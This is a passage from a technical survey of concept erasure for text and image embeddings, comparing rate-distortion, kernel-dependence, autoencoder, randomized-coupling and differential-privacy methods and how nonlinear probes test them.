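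The rate is high when the vectors spread out in many directions. *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi, 2022) introduced FaRM, which raises the average rate within the groups. This alone does not make the groups overlap, because the whole space can expand with them, so FaRM also lowers the overall rate when there is a task to learn. Without a task, lowering the overall rate collapsed all the vectors into a small region and lost most of the information, so FaRM raises both rates instead.

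*Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues, 2023) introduces KRaM, a method that raises the rate within groups and penalises any change in the overall rate from its original value. KRaM also handles properties without distinct groups, such as age, by pushing two vectors apart more strongly when their values of A are closer.

Neither objective guarantees full erasure, even at its optimum. The coding rate is a concave function of M, so the average rate within groups can't exceed the overall rate, and the two are equal when every group has the same M. FaRM's task objective therefore rewards matching M across groups and nothing else about them. The same is true of KRaM when there are two groups of equal size.

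Reversing the sign of every vector in one group leaves all these matrices unchanged, so the objectives can have the same value for two identical groups as for two groups with opposite means. Finite training may well give a better result than this worst case, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

### Matching whole distributions

A loss that compares the groups' entire distributions closes this gap. The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the distance between the groups' average kernel features. Its square is

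MMD² = E[k(z₁, z₁′)] + E[k(z₂, z₂′)] − 2·E[k(z₁, z₂)],

where z₁ and z₁′ are independent draws from one group, and z₂ and z₂′ from the other. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only if the distributions are identical. Take the previous section's groups N(0,1) and N(0,4), which LEACE leaves untouched. With σ = 1, the three averages are 0.577, 0.333 and 0.408, so MMD² is 0.094 and the difference registers.

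*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* trains an orthogonal projection to minimise this quantity. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and the projection removes the rest completely, whereas FaRM and KRaM train networks that may start out invertible and become only nearly non-invertible. A value of zero would mean full erasure, but a projection may be unable to reach it without deleting everything, as with N(0,1) and N(0,4). Training also produces a matrix that is only approximately a projection, and rounding it to the nearest exact one can undo some of the erasure. Small differences in the means can also remain, so one variant first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

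Akbari and colleagues use the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC) in their method, Obliviator. HSIC adds up the squared covariances between functions of Z and functions of A. With characteristic kernels, it is zero exactly when Z and A are independent. For a property with two values, HSIC is a multiple of MMD², so Obliviator differs from density matching mainly in using a neural network as the eraser. Unlike kernel projection, Obliviator applies the kernel to the finished output Z, so the ideal optimum would protect against every probe.

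In practice, a single round of training stalled. Accuracy on both gender and profession fell, levelled off and began to oscillate before erasure was complete. Obliviator therefore repeats two steps:

1. It trains a small encoder to lower the HSIC between Z and A while raising the HSIC between Z and the original vectors, the current input and, if available, the task labels.
2. It looks for functions of Z that have no covariance with A but covary strongly with the things worth keeping. Their values become the input to the next encoder.

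Erasing gender this way from BERT's vectors of the biographies took about eight minutes on one graphics processor. Lowering the probes' accuracy from 60% to chance took two thirds of that time.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because the loss has many local optima and the data are only a sample. To save computation, Obliviator also replaces the Gaussian kernel with a few thousand random features, and a finite set of features is never characteristic.

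The scale of Z also affects the dependence measure. Suppose Z is one point for women and another for men, and the two are 2 units apart. With σ = 1, MMD² is 1.73. Shrinking the distance to 0.1 lowers MMD² to 0.01, yet a probe can still identify the gender every time. Obliviator normalises the vectors so that rescaling doesn't distort the measure.

### Keeping the rest

HSIC is a good test of independence but a questionable measure of what an eraser keeps. Simai and colleagues note that its value depends on the kernel, whereas the retained information I(X;Z) stays the same under any invertible change to Z. Raising the HSIC between X and Z may therefore favour whatever the kernel emphasises.

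They use reconstruction instead. Their encoder computes Z from X alone, and a decoder receives Z together with the true value of A and reconstructs X. The loss has two terms:

average of ‖X − decoder(Z,A)‖² + λ·HSIC(Z,A).

The decoder receives A separately, so the encoder does not need to store it in Z. As long as Z is independent of A, making X more predictable from Z and A means that Z retains more information about X. If both terms reached zero, the theorem in the section on fixed functions would apply, and Z would keep everything except the property. Given Z from a woman's biography and the label "man", the decoder can also output an estimate of the corresponding man's vector.

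Simai and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to the ideal optimum, which training may not reach. In some cases, no training could reach it. For the four vectors in the section on random erasers, a deterministic encoder can hide gender only by giving all four the same output. The decoder then receives no information except the gender, so the best it can do is return the average vector for that gender.

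*MANCE* tries to keep edited vectors within the thin, curved region of the space that vectors from real inputs seem to fill, because edits that leave this region may damage other information. The method trains a nonlinear probe and computes, for each vector, the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. It keeps only the part of that direction along which nearby unedited vectors vary, then reduces the vector's component along the result. It limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to those neighbours. Every eight rounds it trains a new probe from scratch, because a new probe can often find another signal after the most obvious one is removed.

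At best, this procedure ends when newly trained probes of one type fail. None of the quantities it optimises is zero only when the edited vector and the property are independent, so even perfect optimisation would not guarantee full erasure. One extended version removes differences in the groups' means and the two largest differences in their covariances before the loop begins. The edited vector has as many coordinates as the original, so it can go back into the model, while Obliviator's output may have a different number.

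### What a smooth function has to give up

The trained erasers in this section are deterministic, so if X reveals the property, they can hide it only by making the groups' outputs overlap. Neural networks are continuous functions, which limits how they can create this overlap.

Suppose X is a single number that encodes both gender and experience. Experience, u, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for both genders, and X = u for a woman and 1 + u for a man. The ideal eraser outputs u, but this requires a jump at X = 1, where the most experienced women sit next to the least experienced men. A continuous function can instead fold the line there, with Z = |X − 1|. That hides gender completely, but it gives a woman with experience u the same output as a man with experience 1 − u. Without knowing a person's gender, nobody can tell from Z whether their experience is above or below the median. A network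 can approximate the jump with a steep ramp, but its outputs are wrong for the people on the ramp. If there were a gap between the groups, the ramp could fit inside it and nobody's output would be wrong.

Unequal groups create a problem that folding does not solve. Suppose four tight clusters of diameter δ replace the four vectors, with probability 1/2 for each of the women's clusters and 1/3 and 2/3 for the men's. If the network stretches distances by a factor of at most L, the outputs from each cluster lie within Lδ of one another.

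If the outputs are independent of gender, they cannot split into two separate groups of whole clusters, because only the full set of clusters has the same probability for women and men. The four sets of outputs must therefore touch or overlap in a chain, so all outputs lie within 4Lδ of one another. With δ = 0.01 and L = 5, that distance is 0.2, however far apart the clusters were originally. Differences between clusters can survive only at this small scale, where slight errors in training or estimation would blur them.

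A steeper network could split each cluster and send the parts to different places, but it would have to learn the exact position of every cut from a finite sample. A randomized eraser doesn't need to learn these cuts, because it can send any vector in a cluster to one of several well-separated outputs at random, using the probabilities worked out for the original four vectors.

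## Erasing with random draws and with differential privacy noise

Researchers add randomness to representations for two purposes and call both privacy. One is to hide a single property, such as gender, and keep everything else. The other is to make any two people's vectors hard to tell apart, which hides gender along with all their other properties.

### Giving every group the same output distribution

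*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* describes a method for hiding a single property. The method makes every group's outputs follow the same distribution Q, so the output is independent of the group. For each group, a *coupling* determines which vectors go to which outputs. It is a table of probabilities whose row totals are the probabilities of the group's vectors and whose column totals are the probabilities of the outputs under Q.

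If P_a is the distribution of X in group a and Γ_a is the group's coupling, the eraser retains

I(X;Z|A=a) = H(P_a) + H(Q) − H(Γ_a).

For a given Q, the best coupling is therefore the one with the lowest entropy, which packs the probability into a few large entries. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of vectors in each group.
2. If all the groups have the same list of probabilities, match equally probable vectors one to one and stop.
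3. Otherwise, choose the Q with the highest value of H(Q) − Σ p(a)·H(Γ_a). The candidates are the groups' own distributions and one proposed by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for functions that are slow to evaluate.
4. Compute a low-entropy coupling between each group and Q.
5. For each vector, draw an output at random in proportion to the entries in that vector's row.

Finding the coupling with the lowest entropy is NP-hard, so the method uses a greedy algorithm. It matches the largest remaining probability in the group with the largest remaining probability in Q, enters the smaller of the two in the table, subtracts it from both and repeats. The resulting coupling's entropy is within 0.53 bits of the minimum.

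In the example with four vectors, a woman has x1 or x2 with probability 1/2 each, and a man has x3 with probability 1/3 or x4 with probability 2/3. Let Q be the women's distribution. Then x1 always gives output 1 and x2 always gives output 2. For men, the greedy method sends x3 to output 1, and sends x4 to output 2 three quarters of the time and to output 1 otherwise. This retains 1 bit for women and 0.459 bits for men. It is the same eraser as the best biased coin, and other choices of Q give different results:

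| Output distribution Q | Number of outputs | Retained information |
|---|---|---|
| Men's: 1/3, 2/3 | 2 | 0.689 bits |
| Women's: 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 0.730 bits |
| Three cells: 1/3, 1/6, 1/2 | 3 | 0.959 bits |

The last row reaches the limit H(X|A), contrary to the paper's claim about groups with unequal lists. The three-cell map succeeds because it has more outputs than either group has vectors. The quantity in step 3 cannot be positive, because a coupling has at least as much entropy as Q. It is zero when each output comes from only one vector in each group. With two outputs and two vectors per group, that would require pairing the vectors one-to-one across groups, but their probabilities don't match. A third output lets the eraser split x1 and x4 without mixing two vectors of the same gender.

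The paper leaves open which Q is best for unequal groups. The three-cell construction gives the best Q when there are finitely many vectors and each belongs to one group.

A proof by Coban and colleagues contains an even simpler eraser that reaches the limit for two such groups. Given a woman's vector, it draws a man's vector at random, and given a man's, it draws a woman's. It then outputs both vectors, always with the woman's first. Either way, the output is a random woman's vector followed by an independent random man's vector, so it hides the person's gender perfectly. Both vectors are unaltered, so anyone who knows the person's gender can read off the real one exactly.

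### Estimating the distributions

The method assumes that X has finitely many values, that no vector occurs in two groups and that the distributions are known. The paper's synthetic data fit the first two assumptions. The researchers placed random points in three dimensions, assigned each point to one of two groups and sampled 10,000 vectors from each group. Iterative nullspace projection and LEACE kept much of the information about X but leaked the property. FaRM and KRaM, which spread each group out, hid the property well but lost much of the other information about X. The coupling method showed no leakage, and it reached H(X|A) when the groups' lists matched.

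The researchers also erased gender from GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and religion from vectors that an OpenAI embedding model computed for online comments. They estimated each group's distribution with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. In both tests, the method leaked less about the erased property than every other method, and the original vectors could be reconstructed from its output about as easily as from the output of FaRM or KRaM. When they trained a model to score the comments' toxicity from the erased vectors, its scores depended less on religion than with any other eraser, and its error rose only slightly.

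These results are weaker evidence about new data than they seem. The comment vectors have 3,072 coordinates, and in so many dimensions a density estimate can show little beyond where the sample points are. The coupling is a table with one row for each sample point, so a new comment has no row. Each group also has its own table, and the eraser needs a comment's group to pick the right one. The labels provide the group for the fitted sample, but a new vector needs either a label or a classifier's guess, and the guarantee does not cover wrong guesses.

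If the groups overlap, the linear program from Rassouli and Gündüz has to take the place of the couplings.

Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that the output keeps what a task needs. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) maximises what the output reveals about a chosen variable, such as occupation, while keeping the output independent of A and limiting its rate, roughly the number of bits it takes up. Above a certain rate, the limit has no effect because the best private output already fits within it.

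### Making any two vectors hard to tell apart

An eraser satisfies *local differential privacy* with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

P(Z ∈ S | x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ S | x′).

"Local" means each person adds the noise before sharing the vector, so nobody has to trust a central database. At ε = 0 the output is independent of X, while a large ε gives almost no privacy guarantee.

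A fixed function satisfies this condition only if it is constant. Suppose f satisfies it and f(x) = z. Given x, the output z has probability 1, so by the inequality z has probability at least e^(−ε), which is positive, given any other input x′. But a fixed function gives each output a probability of either 0 or 1, so f(x′) must also be z. Differential privacy therefore requires randomness for all data, whereas hiding gender requires it only for some.

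The three-cell eraser is random, but it still fails this test for every finite ε, because it always sends x2 to cell 3 and never sends x3 there.

The usual way to satisfy the condition is to add *Laplace noise* to each coordinate, drawn independently with density (1/2b)·e^(−|r|/b). The right scale b depends on the *sensitivity* Δ, the largest possible value of Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| for any two vectors. With b = Δ/ε, the densities of an output z under x and x′ have the ratio

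exp( Σ(|zᵢ − x′ᵢ| − |zᵢ − xᵢ|) / b ) ≤ exp( Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / b ) ≤ e^ε.

A network's raw vectors have no obvious maximum size, so the eraser has to bound them first. Dividing each vector by the sum of its entries' absolute values ensures any two vectors differ by at most 2, which gives b = 2/ε.

After the division, the coordinates of a 768-dimensional vector have an average size of 1/768, or 0.0013. At ε = 10 the average size of the noise is 0.2, about 150 times as large. Spreading a signal over all the coordinates does not overcome this noise, so the encoder has to learn to put most of a vector's weight on a few of them.

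### What it costs to hide everything

Averaging the inequality over women's and men's vectors gives the same inequality for the two groups. If the groups are equally common, the odds of either gender start at one to one, and seeing the output can raise them to at most e^ε to one. No probe can therefore guess gender correctly more than a fraction e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time.

The same inequality limits what the output reveals about everything else. The overall probability of an output z is an average of P(z|x′) over all inputs x′, so P(z|x)/P(z) is at most e^ε. The retained information I(X;Z) is the average logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most ε nats, or about 1.44·ε bits.

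| ε | Best possible guess of a balanced binary property | Most the output can retain about X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 0.14 bits |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.44 bits |
| 8 | 99.97% | 11.5 bits |

Hiding only gender can preserve far more information than differential privacy does. If the 397,340 biographies are the whole population and each has a different vector, X has 18.6 bits of entropy. Gender accounts for at most one of them, so a randomized eraser can hide gender completely and retain at least 17.6 bits. An eraser with differential privacy at ε = 1 retains at most 1.44 bits. To retain 17.6, it would need an ε of at least 12.2, and the guarantee would then allow someone to guess gender correctly 99.9995% of the time.

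Differential privacy noise removes more useful information, but it protects every property at once, including those nobody thought to list. In *Differential Privacy for Transformer Embeddings with Nonparametric Variational Information Bottleneck*, El Zein and Henderson (2026) explain that the reason to hide everything is that nobody can be certain what an attacker might deduce from the available information.

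Differential privacy also holds whatever the attacker already knows. Suppose a colleague knows that someone's vector is either x1 or x3. The three-cell eraser always sends x3 to cell 1, but it sends x1 to cell 2 a third of the time. If the colleague sees cell 2, the vector must be x1, so the person must be a woman. The eraser made the output independent of gender in the whole population, but not among people whose vectors are x1 or x3. With differential privacy, seeing the output could change the colleague's odds that the person is a woman by at most a factor of e^ε.

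### Text encoders that add noise

Lyu, He and Li (2020), in *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, added Laplace noise to BERT's vectors. A user's phone would compute the vector, add the noise and send the result to a server for classification. They trained the server's classifier on noisy vectors to make it robust to the noise.

They reported almost no loss of accuracy, even at ε = 0.05. On blog posts with ten possible topics, the classifier was right 96.7% of the time, compared with 97.1% without noise. This should have been a warning, because under differential privacy a classifier's accuracy can be at most e^ε times that of always choosing the most common answer. The most common topic covered 34.2% of the posts, so at ε = 0.05 no classifier could have been right more than 35.9% of the time.

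Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, found that Lyu and colleagues had underestimated the sensitivity. Lyu and colleagues had rescaled every coordinate to lie between 0 and 1 and concluded that the sensitivity was 1, which is true only of a single coordinate. The vectors (0,1,…,1) and (1,0,…,0) differ by 1 in every coordinate, so the sensitivity can be as large as the number of coordinates. The reported values of ε must be multiplied by that number. For BERT's 768 coordinates, a reported ε of 0.05 becomes 38.4, which is too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

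The intended guarantee was also defined for pairs of texts that differ in only one word. An author's gender affects many words, and the protection weakens with each additional word that differs.

On the blog posts, though, the noise did lower a newly trained probe's average accuracy on the author's gender and age group, from 66% to 50%. Much like the evidence for adversarial training, this result covers only one kind of probe.

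Maheshwari and colleagues built their own encoder, FEDERATE, which divides each vector by the sum of its absolute values and adds noise of scale 2/ε. An adversary with a gradient reversal layer then trains the encoder to hide the property in the noisy vector. They compared it with its two components and with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), using the biographies and a set of tweets whose authors' race they approximated by dialect:

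| Method | Accuracy on occupation | Probe's accuracy on gender | Accuracy on sentiment | Probe's accuracy on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 79.3% | 75.9% | 72.1% | 86.6% |
| INLP | 76.0% | 59.9% | 67.6% | 80.3% |
| Adversary only | 79.0% | 69.5% | 75.2% | 88.1% |
| Noise only | 77.9% | 62.2% | 71.5% | 66.3% |
| FEDERATE | 77.8% | 56.9% | 75.2% | 61.7% |

On the tweets, the adversary did not help hide race by itself, but it did when combined with noise. FEDERATE also reduced the typical gap between women's and men's recognition rates on the biographies from 15.9 to 11.0 percentage points. On data about faces and incomes, FEDERATE leaked slightly more than noise alone but treated the groups more equally.

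The researchers used values of ε between 8 and 20. Even at ε = 8, the guarantee permits a probe that is right 99.97% of the time, so it does not explain why their probe was right only 57% of the time on gender. A better probe might be more accurate.

ε is a poor guide even for comparing methods. *Beyond Theoretical Bounds* (2026) tested systems that rewrite text under local differential privacy, with ε set to 250, 1,000 and 2,500. Methods that replace individual tokens had smaller nominal values of ε than others, but their outputs were easier to tell apart by the study's empirical measure. These methods preserved more of the information needed for the task and protected the writer's gender less.

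### Aiming the noise

Adding the same amount of noise everywhere makes a representation much less useful, so recent methods try to put the noise where it helps most. *STAMP* (2026) argues that treating all words alike wastes protection on uninformative words and gives too little to words that are both sensitive and useful for the task.

El Zein and Henderson train the noise together with the task. A layer on top of BERT turns each token's vector into a mean, a variance and a weight, and the system shares a random sample from the resulting distribution. A penalty on the information in the sample increases the noise, while the task loss keeps it low where the task needs precision. Transformers normally have a *skip connection*, which adds a layer's input to its output. They remove it because it would have let the original vector bypass the noise. One of their two privacy measures compares a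 text's output with that of a text drawn from the data, so it describes typical risk, not worst-case risk.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPARSE, a system that lets the user name what to hide. SPARSE learns which coordinates distinguish sentences that contain the sensitive words from copies without them, then adds most of the noise to those coordinates.

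They tested it on clinical notes with an attack that tries to reconstruct the text from the vector. At ε = 10, the attack recovered the sensitive words about a patient's sex 28% of the time, compared with 43% under uniform noise and 88% with no protection. The 28% measures how often the attack reproduced particular words, not how well it could predict sex, since a coin flip would predict sex more accurately than that. A probe trained to predict sex from all the coordinates could do much better. In another test, protecting a gender-related word reduced leakage of that word by 61%, but leakage of similar words by only 41%.

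SPARSE has a weaker formal guarantee than ordinary differential privacy. The guarantee allows the ratio of output probabilities to grow with the distance between two vectors, measured relative to the noise. If the learned mask assigns zero to a coordinate, the system adds almost no noise there, and a difference in that coordinate counts as a thousand times its actual size. The theorem of Tsai and colleagues therefore offers little protection when the mask misses a coordinate that reveals the secret.

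### Stating the secret in the guarantee

*Pufferfish privacy* puts the choice of secret into the definition. As *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) describes it, the user lists the statements to protect, such as "Bob has cancer", and the prior distributions an attacker might use to make inferences. For gender and a single prior, the condition is

P(Z ∈ S | woman) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ S | man),

and the same with the groups exchanged. Full erasure is the case ε = 0. The limit on guessing gender is the same as under differential privacy, but ε no longer limits what the output retains about the rest of X.

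A fixed function can meet this condition, for example one that merges x1 with x3 and x2 with x4. Each output has probability 1/2 for women, while for men the probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. The largest ratio between the two groups' probabilities is 1.5, so the function satisfies the condition with ε = ln 1.5, or 0.41. The bound on guessing accuracy is 60%, close to the actual 58%, and the output retains 0.98 bits.

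*Sliced Rényi Pufferfish Privacy* (2025) lists several applications, including attribute privacy and the release of household electricity readings. Its privacy framework seems the natural way to relax full erasure, because it permits a small leak of the chosen property without spoiling the rest of the vector. However, someone has to specify the priors, and protecting against the colleague who knows that a vector is x1 or x3 requires including that colleague's prior.

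### Drawing once and keeping the draw secret

All these guarantees assume that the recipient doesn't know the random numbers. Suppose the three-cell eraser draws 0.8 and picks the point 80% of the way along the vector's segment. That point falls in cell 2 for x1, in cell 1 for x3 and in cell 3 for x2 and x4. Someone who knows the draw can therefore tell that cell 2 means a woman and cell 1 means a man. Any other draw causes the same problem, because the eraser becomes a fixed function once the draw is known, and for these four vectors only a constant function hides gender. Publishing the random seed, as researchers often do so that others can reproduce an experiment, would therefore undo the erasure.

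Repeating the draw is just as dangerous, because some pairs of cells can come from only one vector. Two independent draws from the three-cell eraser reveal gender with certainty for 24% of people, and the best guess is right 68% of the time overall. After ten draws it is right 98% of the time. Each draw on its own satisfies the Pufferfish condition with ε = 0, so the ε for several draws together can exceed the sum of their separate values.

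With differential privacy, repeated draws can reveal more about the property. If each draw satisfies the condition with ε, then k independent draws together satisfy it with kε. Ten draws at ε = 0.1 raise the maximum accuracy of guessing gender from 52.5% to 73%. The protection weakens gradually, but an operator still has to count the draws.

Repeated draws can also reveal how much noise was added. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, studied text vectors released with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, a common defence because it hardly affects later tasks. An attacker who submits one text ten times to a system with 768-dimensional vectors can estimate the noise's standard deviation to within about 1%. The average of the ten returned vectors is also closer to the clean vector, since averaging n copies divides the noise's standard deviation by √n.

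An attacker cannot do this with someone else's text if the system releases its vector only once. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a denoising network that needs just one noisy copy of each text, and passed its output to a model that reconstructs the text. The reconstructions scored about two and a half times as high for overlap with the original text as those from a reconstruction model without the denoiser. So a single draw is not enough to protect the text if the noise is small. The researchers chose this attack because many people assume that small noise is safe.

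An eraser that hides one property can compute its random number from a secret key and the person's identifier, instead of storing the first output. The same vector then always produces the same output. Neither method fully protects someone who publishes several versions of a biography.

### Different decisions for identical people

Suppose a recruiter interviews everyone whose output is cell 3. That includes all the women with x2, who are half of the women, and three quarters of the men with x4, who are two thirds of the men. Half of each group therefore gets an interview, but a quarter of the men with x4 miss out only because of the random draw. Storing the draw gives each man the same answer every time he applies, but two men with identical vectors can still get different answers.

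If the recruiter ran the eraser many times and interviewed anyone who landed in cell 3 more than half the time, all the men with x4 would get an interview. The interview rates would then be 2/3 for men and 1/2 for women, so averaging away the randomness brings back the difference between the groups.

Differential privacy makes decisions even less consistent, because it limits how much an eraser's output probabilities can differ between any two people. At ε = 1, a recruiter who relies on a single noisy output and selects the best candidate 73% of the time will also select the worst one at least 27% of the time.

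## Testing the result with nonlinear probes

LEACE guards only against linear probes, and a trained eraser's guarantee holds only if training reaches the optimum, which it may not. Researchers therefore usually train new probes on a finished eraser's output to find out what it hides.

### The procedure

The test needs three separate sets of examples with known values of A: a fitting set, a probe set and a test set.

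1. Fit the eraser on the fitting set, freeze it, and apply it to all three sets.
2. Train new probes of several kinds and sizes on the erased vectors in the probe set. Hold back part of this set to choose the best probe and its settings.
3. Score the chosen probe on the test set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the unerased vectors, and work out how often someone would be right by always guessing the most common value.
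5. Train a classifier for the task on the erased vectors, and report its accuracy beside the probe's.

He and colleagues split their data this way. They also keep all images of one patient in the same set, since a probe could otherwise identify the patient instead of the property.

Their results on CelebA, a set of 202,599 labelled face photos, show why the separation matters. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a random image with the property scores higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, a linear probe trained and scored on the fitting set always got exactly 0.5, but LEACE's formula guarantees this result, so we learn nothing from it. New linear probes scored on new images averaged about 0.55, and neural network probes averaged between 0.86 and 0.90, depending on the model that computed the vectors.

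The probes must also be strong. Simai and colleagues note that much of the earlier work used a neural network with a single hidden layer of 100 units, the default in a popular software library. Their main probe has five hidden layers of 128 units. Akbari and colleagues train a smaller network three times, add a support vector machine with seven different settings, and report the highest of the ten accuracies. Using both kinds of probe matters because they had already seen a support vector machine recover gender where neural networks failed.

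### How the erasers compare

Most comparisons use the biographies and two sets of tweets. For the biographies, the property is gender and the task is to predict profession. For the tweets, the property is race, approximated by dialect, and the task is to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentions another user.

Akbari and colleagues attacked five older erasers on BERT's vectors. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is linear, AdS fine-tunes the language model against an adversary, kSAL uses kernels, and FaRM and KRaM spread each group out. The table shows how often the best of the ten probes recovered the property from whichever older eraser leaked least:

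| Data | Property | Always guessing the most common value | Original BERT | BERT fine-tuned for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Gender | 53.7% | about 62% | about 68% |
| Tweets, sentiment | Race | 63.1% | about 72% | about 76% |
| Tweets, mention | Race | 50% | about 62% | about 62% |

Every older method therefore leaked at least this much. On vectors from GPT-2, another early language model, FaRM and KRaM also damaged the task badly, leaving profession almost impossible to predict. Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, which minimises a kernel measure of dependence, reduced the probes' accuracy to near the guessing rate on all three datasets.

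The table from Maheshwari and colleagues in the previous section also gives task accuracy for INLP and an adversary, but those figures come from different probes and a different encoder, so they can't be ranked with the ones here.

Simai and colleagues compared Obliviator with their conditional autoencoder, whose decoder receives the true label. Both methods can trade leakage for task accuracy, so a fair comparison fixes one and looks at the other. Here are the results on the biographies at roughly equal leakage:

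| Language model | Gender, after erasure | Profession, before erasure | Profession, autoencoder | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 80.5% | 74% | 56–61% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 84.8% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 83.4% | 81% | 66–74% |

Always guessing "professor" would be right about 30% of the time. On BERT, the low end of Obliviator's range comes from training without profession labels and the high end from training with them. The autoencoder was trained without those labels, so its lead is impressive. In the LLaMA row, which looks best, the methods are compared at a point where probes still beat guessing by nine percentage points. On GPT-2, with gender accuracy at about 58%, the autoencoder kept 70% accuracy on profession and Obliviator kept 56% to 65%.

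Late in training, removing more gender information also lowered accuracy on profession. After the autoencoder had made 200 passes through the BERT data, accuracy was 60.4% on gender and 76.3% on profession. After 500 passes, it was 54.7% and 72.3%, a drop of about six points on gender and four on profession.

Such figures also depend on which run is reported. Akbari and colleagues reported the worst curve among their runs, while Simai and colleagues trained each configuration with five random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off. Simai and colleagues did this for every method, so their ranking is probably sound, but a user who trains the autoencoder once should expect a somewhat worse result.

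They also attacked the autoencoder's output with other kinds of probe. Each cell gives accuracy on the property, then on the task:

| Probe | Biographies: gender, profession | Tweets: race, sentiment | Tweets: race, mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 53.7%, 30% | 63.1%, 54.6% | 50.1%, 50% |
| Four-layer neural network | 55.6%, 73.3% | 64.1%, 67.2% | 52.9%, 69.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3%, 75.4% | 63.8%, 65.4% | 56.0%, 70.7% |
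| Nearest neighbours | 56.8%, 74.8% | 62.4%, 62.1% | 57.3%, 70.3% |

The nearest-neighbours probe, which copies the labels of the most similar vectors, is one of the simplest, but it recovered the most information about gender. On the mention tweets it beat guessing by seven points, compared with three for the neural network, so testing with only the neural network would have underestimated the leakage by more than half.

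*MANCE* reports that its extended version leaks less than Obliviator. The evaluation covers 119 settings, with 13 language models and 40 attributes of the CelebA faces. It compares erasers under equal limits on how far accuracy on control properties may fall. This is a broader check than accuracy on a single task, since an eraser can preserve profession and still damage other information, but it also means that the results can't be compared directly with those in the tables above.

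### What a failed probe shows

A probe's accuracy gives only a lower bound on leakage. The 56.8% accuracy on gender implies that the autoencoder's output contains at least 0.009 bits about gender, out of a possible 0.996, but a better probe might find more.

One method that Simai and colleagues tested edits a language model's vectors so that those for toxic prompts have the same mean and covariance as those for other prompts. New probes identified toxic prompts from the edited vectors with 71.3% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers inverted the edit and retrained the probes, accuracy rose to 84.9%. Inverting an edit cannot add information, so the edited vectors already contained the extra information and the probes had failed to detect it.

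Accuracy can also hide leakage when one group is larger. Suppose 63% of tweets are in Standard American English, as in the sentiment data, and an eraser has two equally common outputs. Standard American English makes up 76% of the tweets with one output and 50% of those with the other. Always guessing Standard American English is then optimal, so no probe can beat 63% accuracy, but the output still contains 0.05 bits about dialect and a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.64. Accuracy near the guessing rate is weaker evidence of erasure on the sentiment tweets than on the balanced mention tweets, and a test on unequal groups should also report AUROC or the probe's loss.

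Akbari and colleagues tested whether a probe could fit even its own training data. By the end of the erasure, a five-layer network's training accuracy on gender had fallen almost to the guessing rate. This suggests that the two groups' vectors overlap, though the researchers caution that a flexible enough probe can fit any finite sample in a high-dimensional space.

A *permutation test* does without a probe. It measures the dependence between Z and A, then shuffles the labels many times and measures it again. If the real labels give a higher value than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test rejects independence. Simai and colleagues ran it on 20 separate samples of tweets at each of three sizes:

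| Vectors | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unerased | 20 of 20 rejected | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, mention | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Autoencoder, sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If Z and race were independent, about one sample in 20 would fail by chance. So some dependence remains, even though the same vectors passed every test with 1,000 tweets. The eraser reduced the dependence measure at least 67-fold, but whether an attacker can exploit the remaining dependence depends partly on how many labelled examples the attacker has.

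### Bounds that cover every probe

If an eraser has only a few possible outputs, testing can give an upper limit on leakage. The best possible probe is then no mystery: for each output, it guesses the group that produces that output more often. With two equally common groups, it is right with probability

(1 + r)/2,

where r is the total variation distance between the groups, the largest gap in probability over all sets of outputs.

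Counting outputs in a test set gives an estimate r̂ of this distance. Suppose there are m outputs, n women and n men. For any one set of outputs, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, limits the chance that the sample understates the gap by t or more to e^(−nt²). There are 2ᵐ sets, so the chance of such an error in any of them is at most 2ᵐ·e^(−nt²). Setting this to δ and solving for t gives, with confidence 1 − δ,

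r ≤ r̂ + √((m·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n).

For example, if an eraser with 64 outputs is tested on 50,000 women and 50,000 men, the margin at 95% confidence is 0.031. If r̂ is 0.02, no probe can be right more than about 52.5% of the time, whatever its size or computation. The researcher doesn't need to train any probes to get this limit. The calculation also works for a randomized eraser that makes one independent draw per person, provided the attacker does not know the random numbers.

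An eraser with few outputs loses detail about X. With 64 outputs, it can retain at most 6 bits, enough to tell 28 professions apart but not to support many other uses. With more outputs, the bound on accuracy soon becomes useless. For 1,000 outputs and 10,000 people of each gender, the margin alone raises the bound by 13 percentage points.

An ordinary erased vector has hundreds of coordinates, so nearly every person has a different output and this bound is uninformative. Collecting more data would not help much, because the eraser could have used a secret key to encode gender in the low-order digits of the vector's coordinates. Without the key, a sample of those vectors could look just like a sample in which the digits and gender were unrelated. Ruling this out requires assumptions about how the eraser works or how much computation the attacker has.

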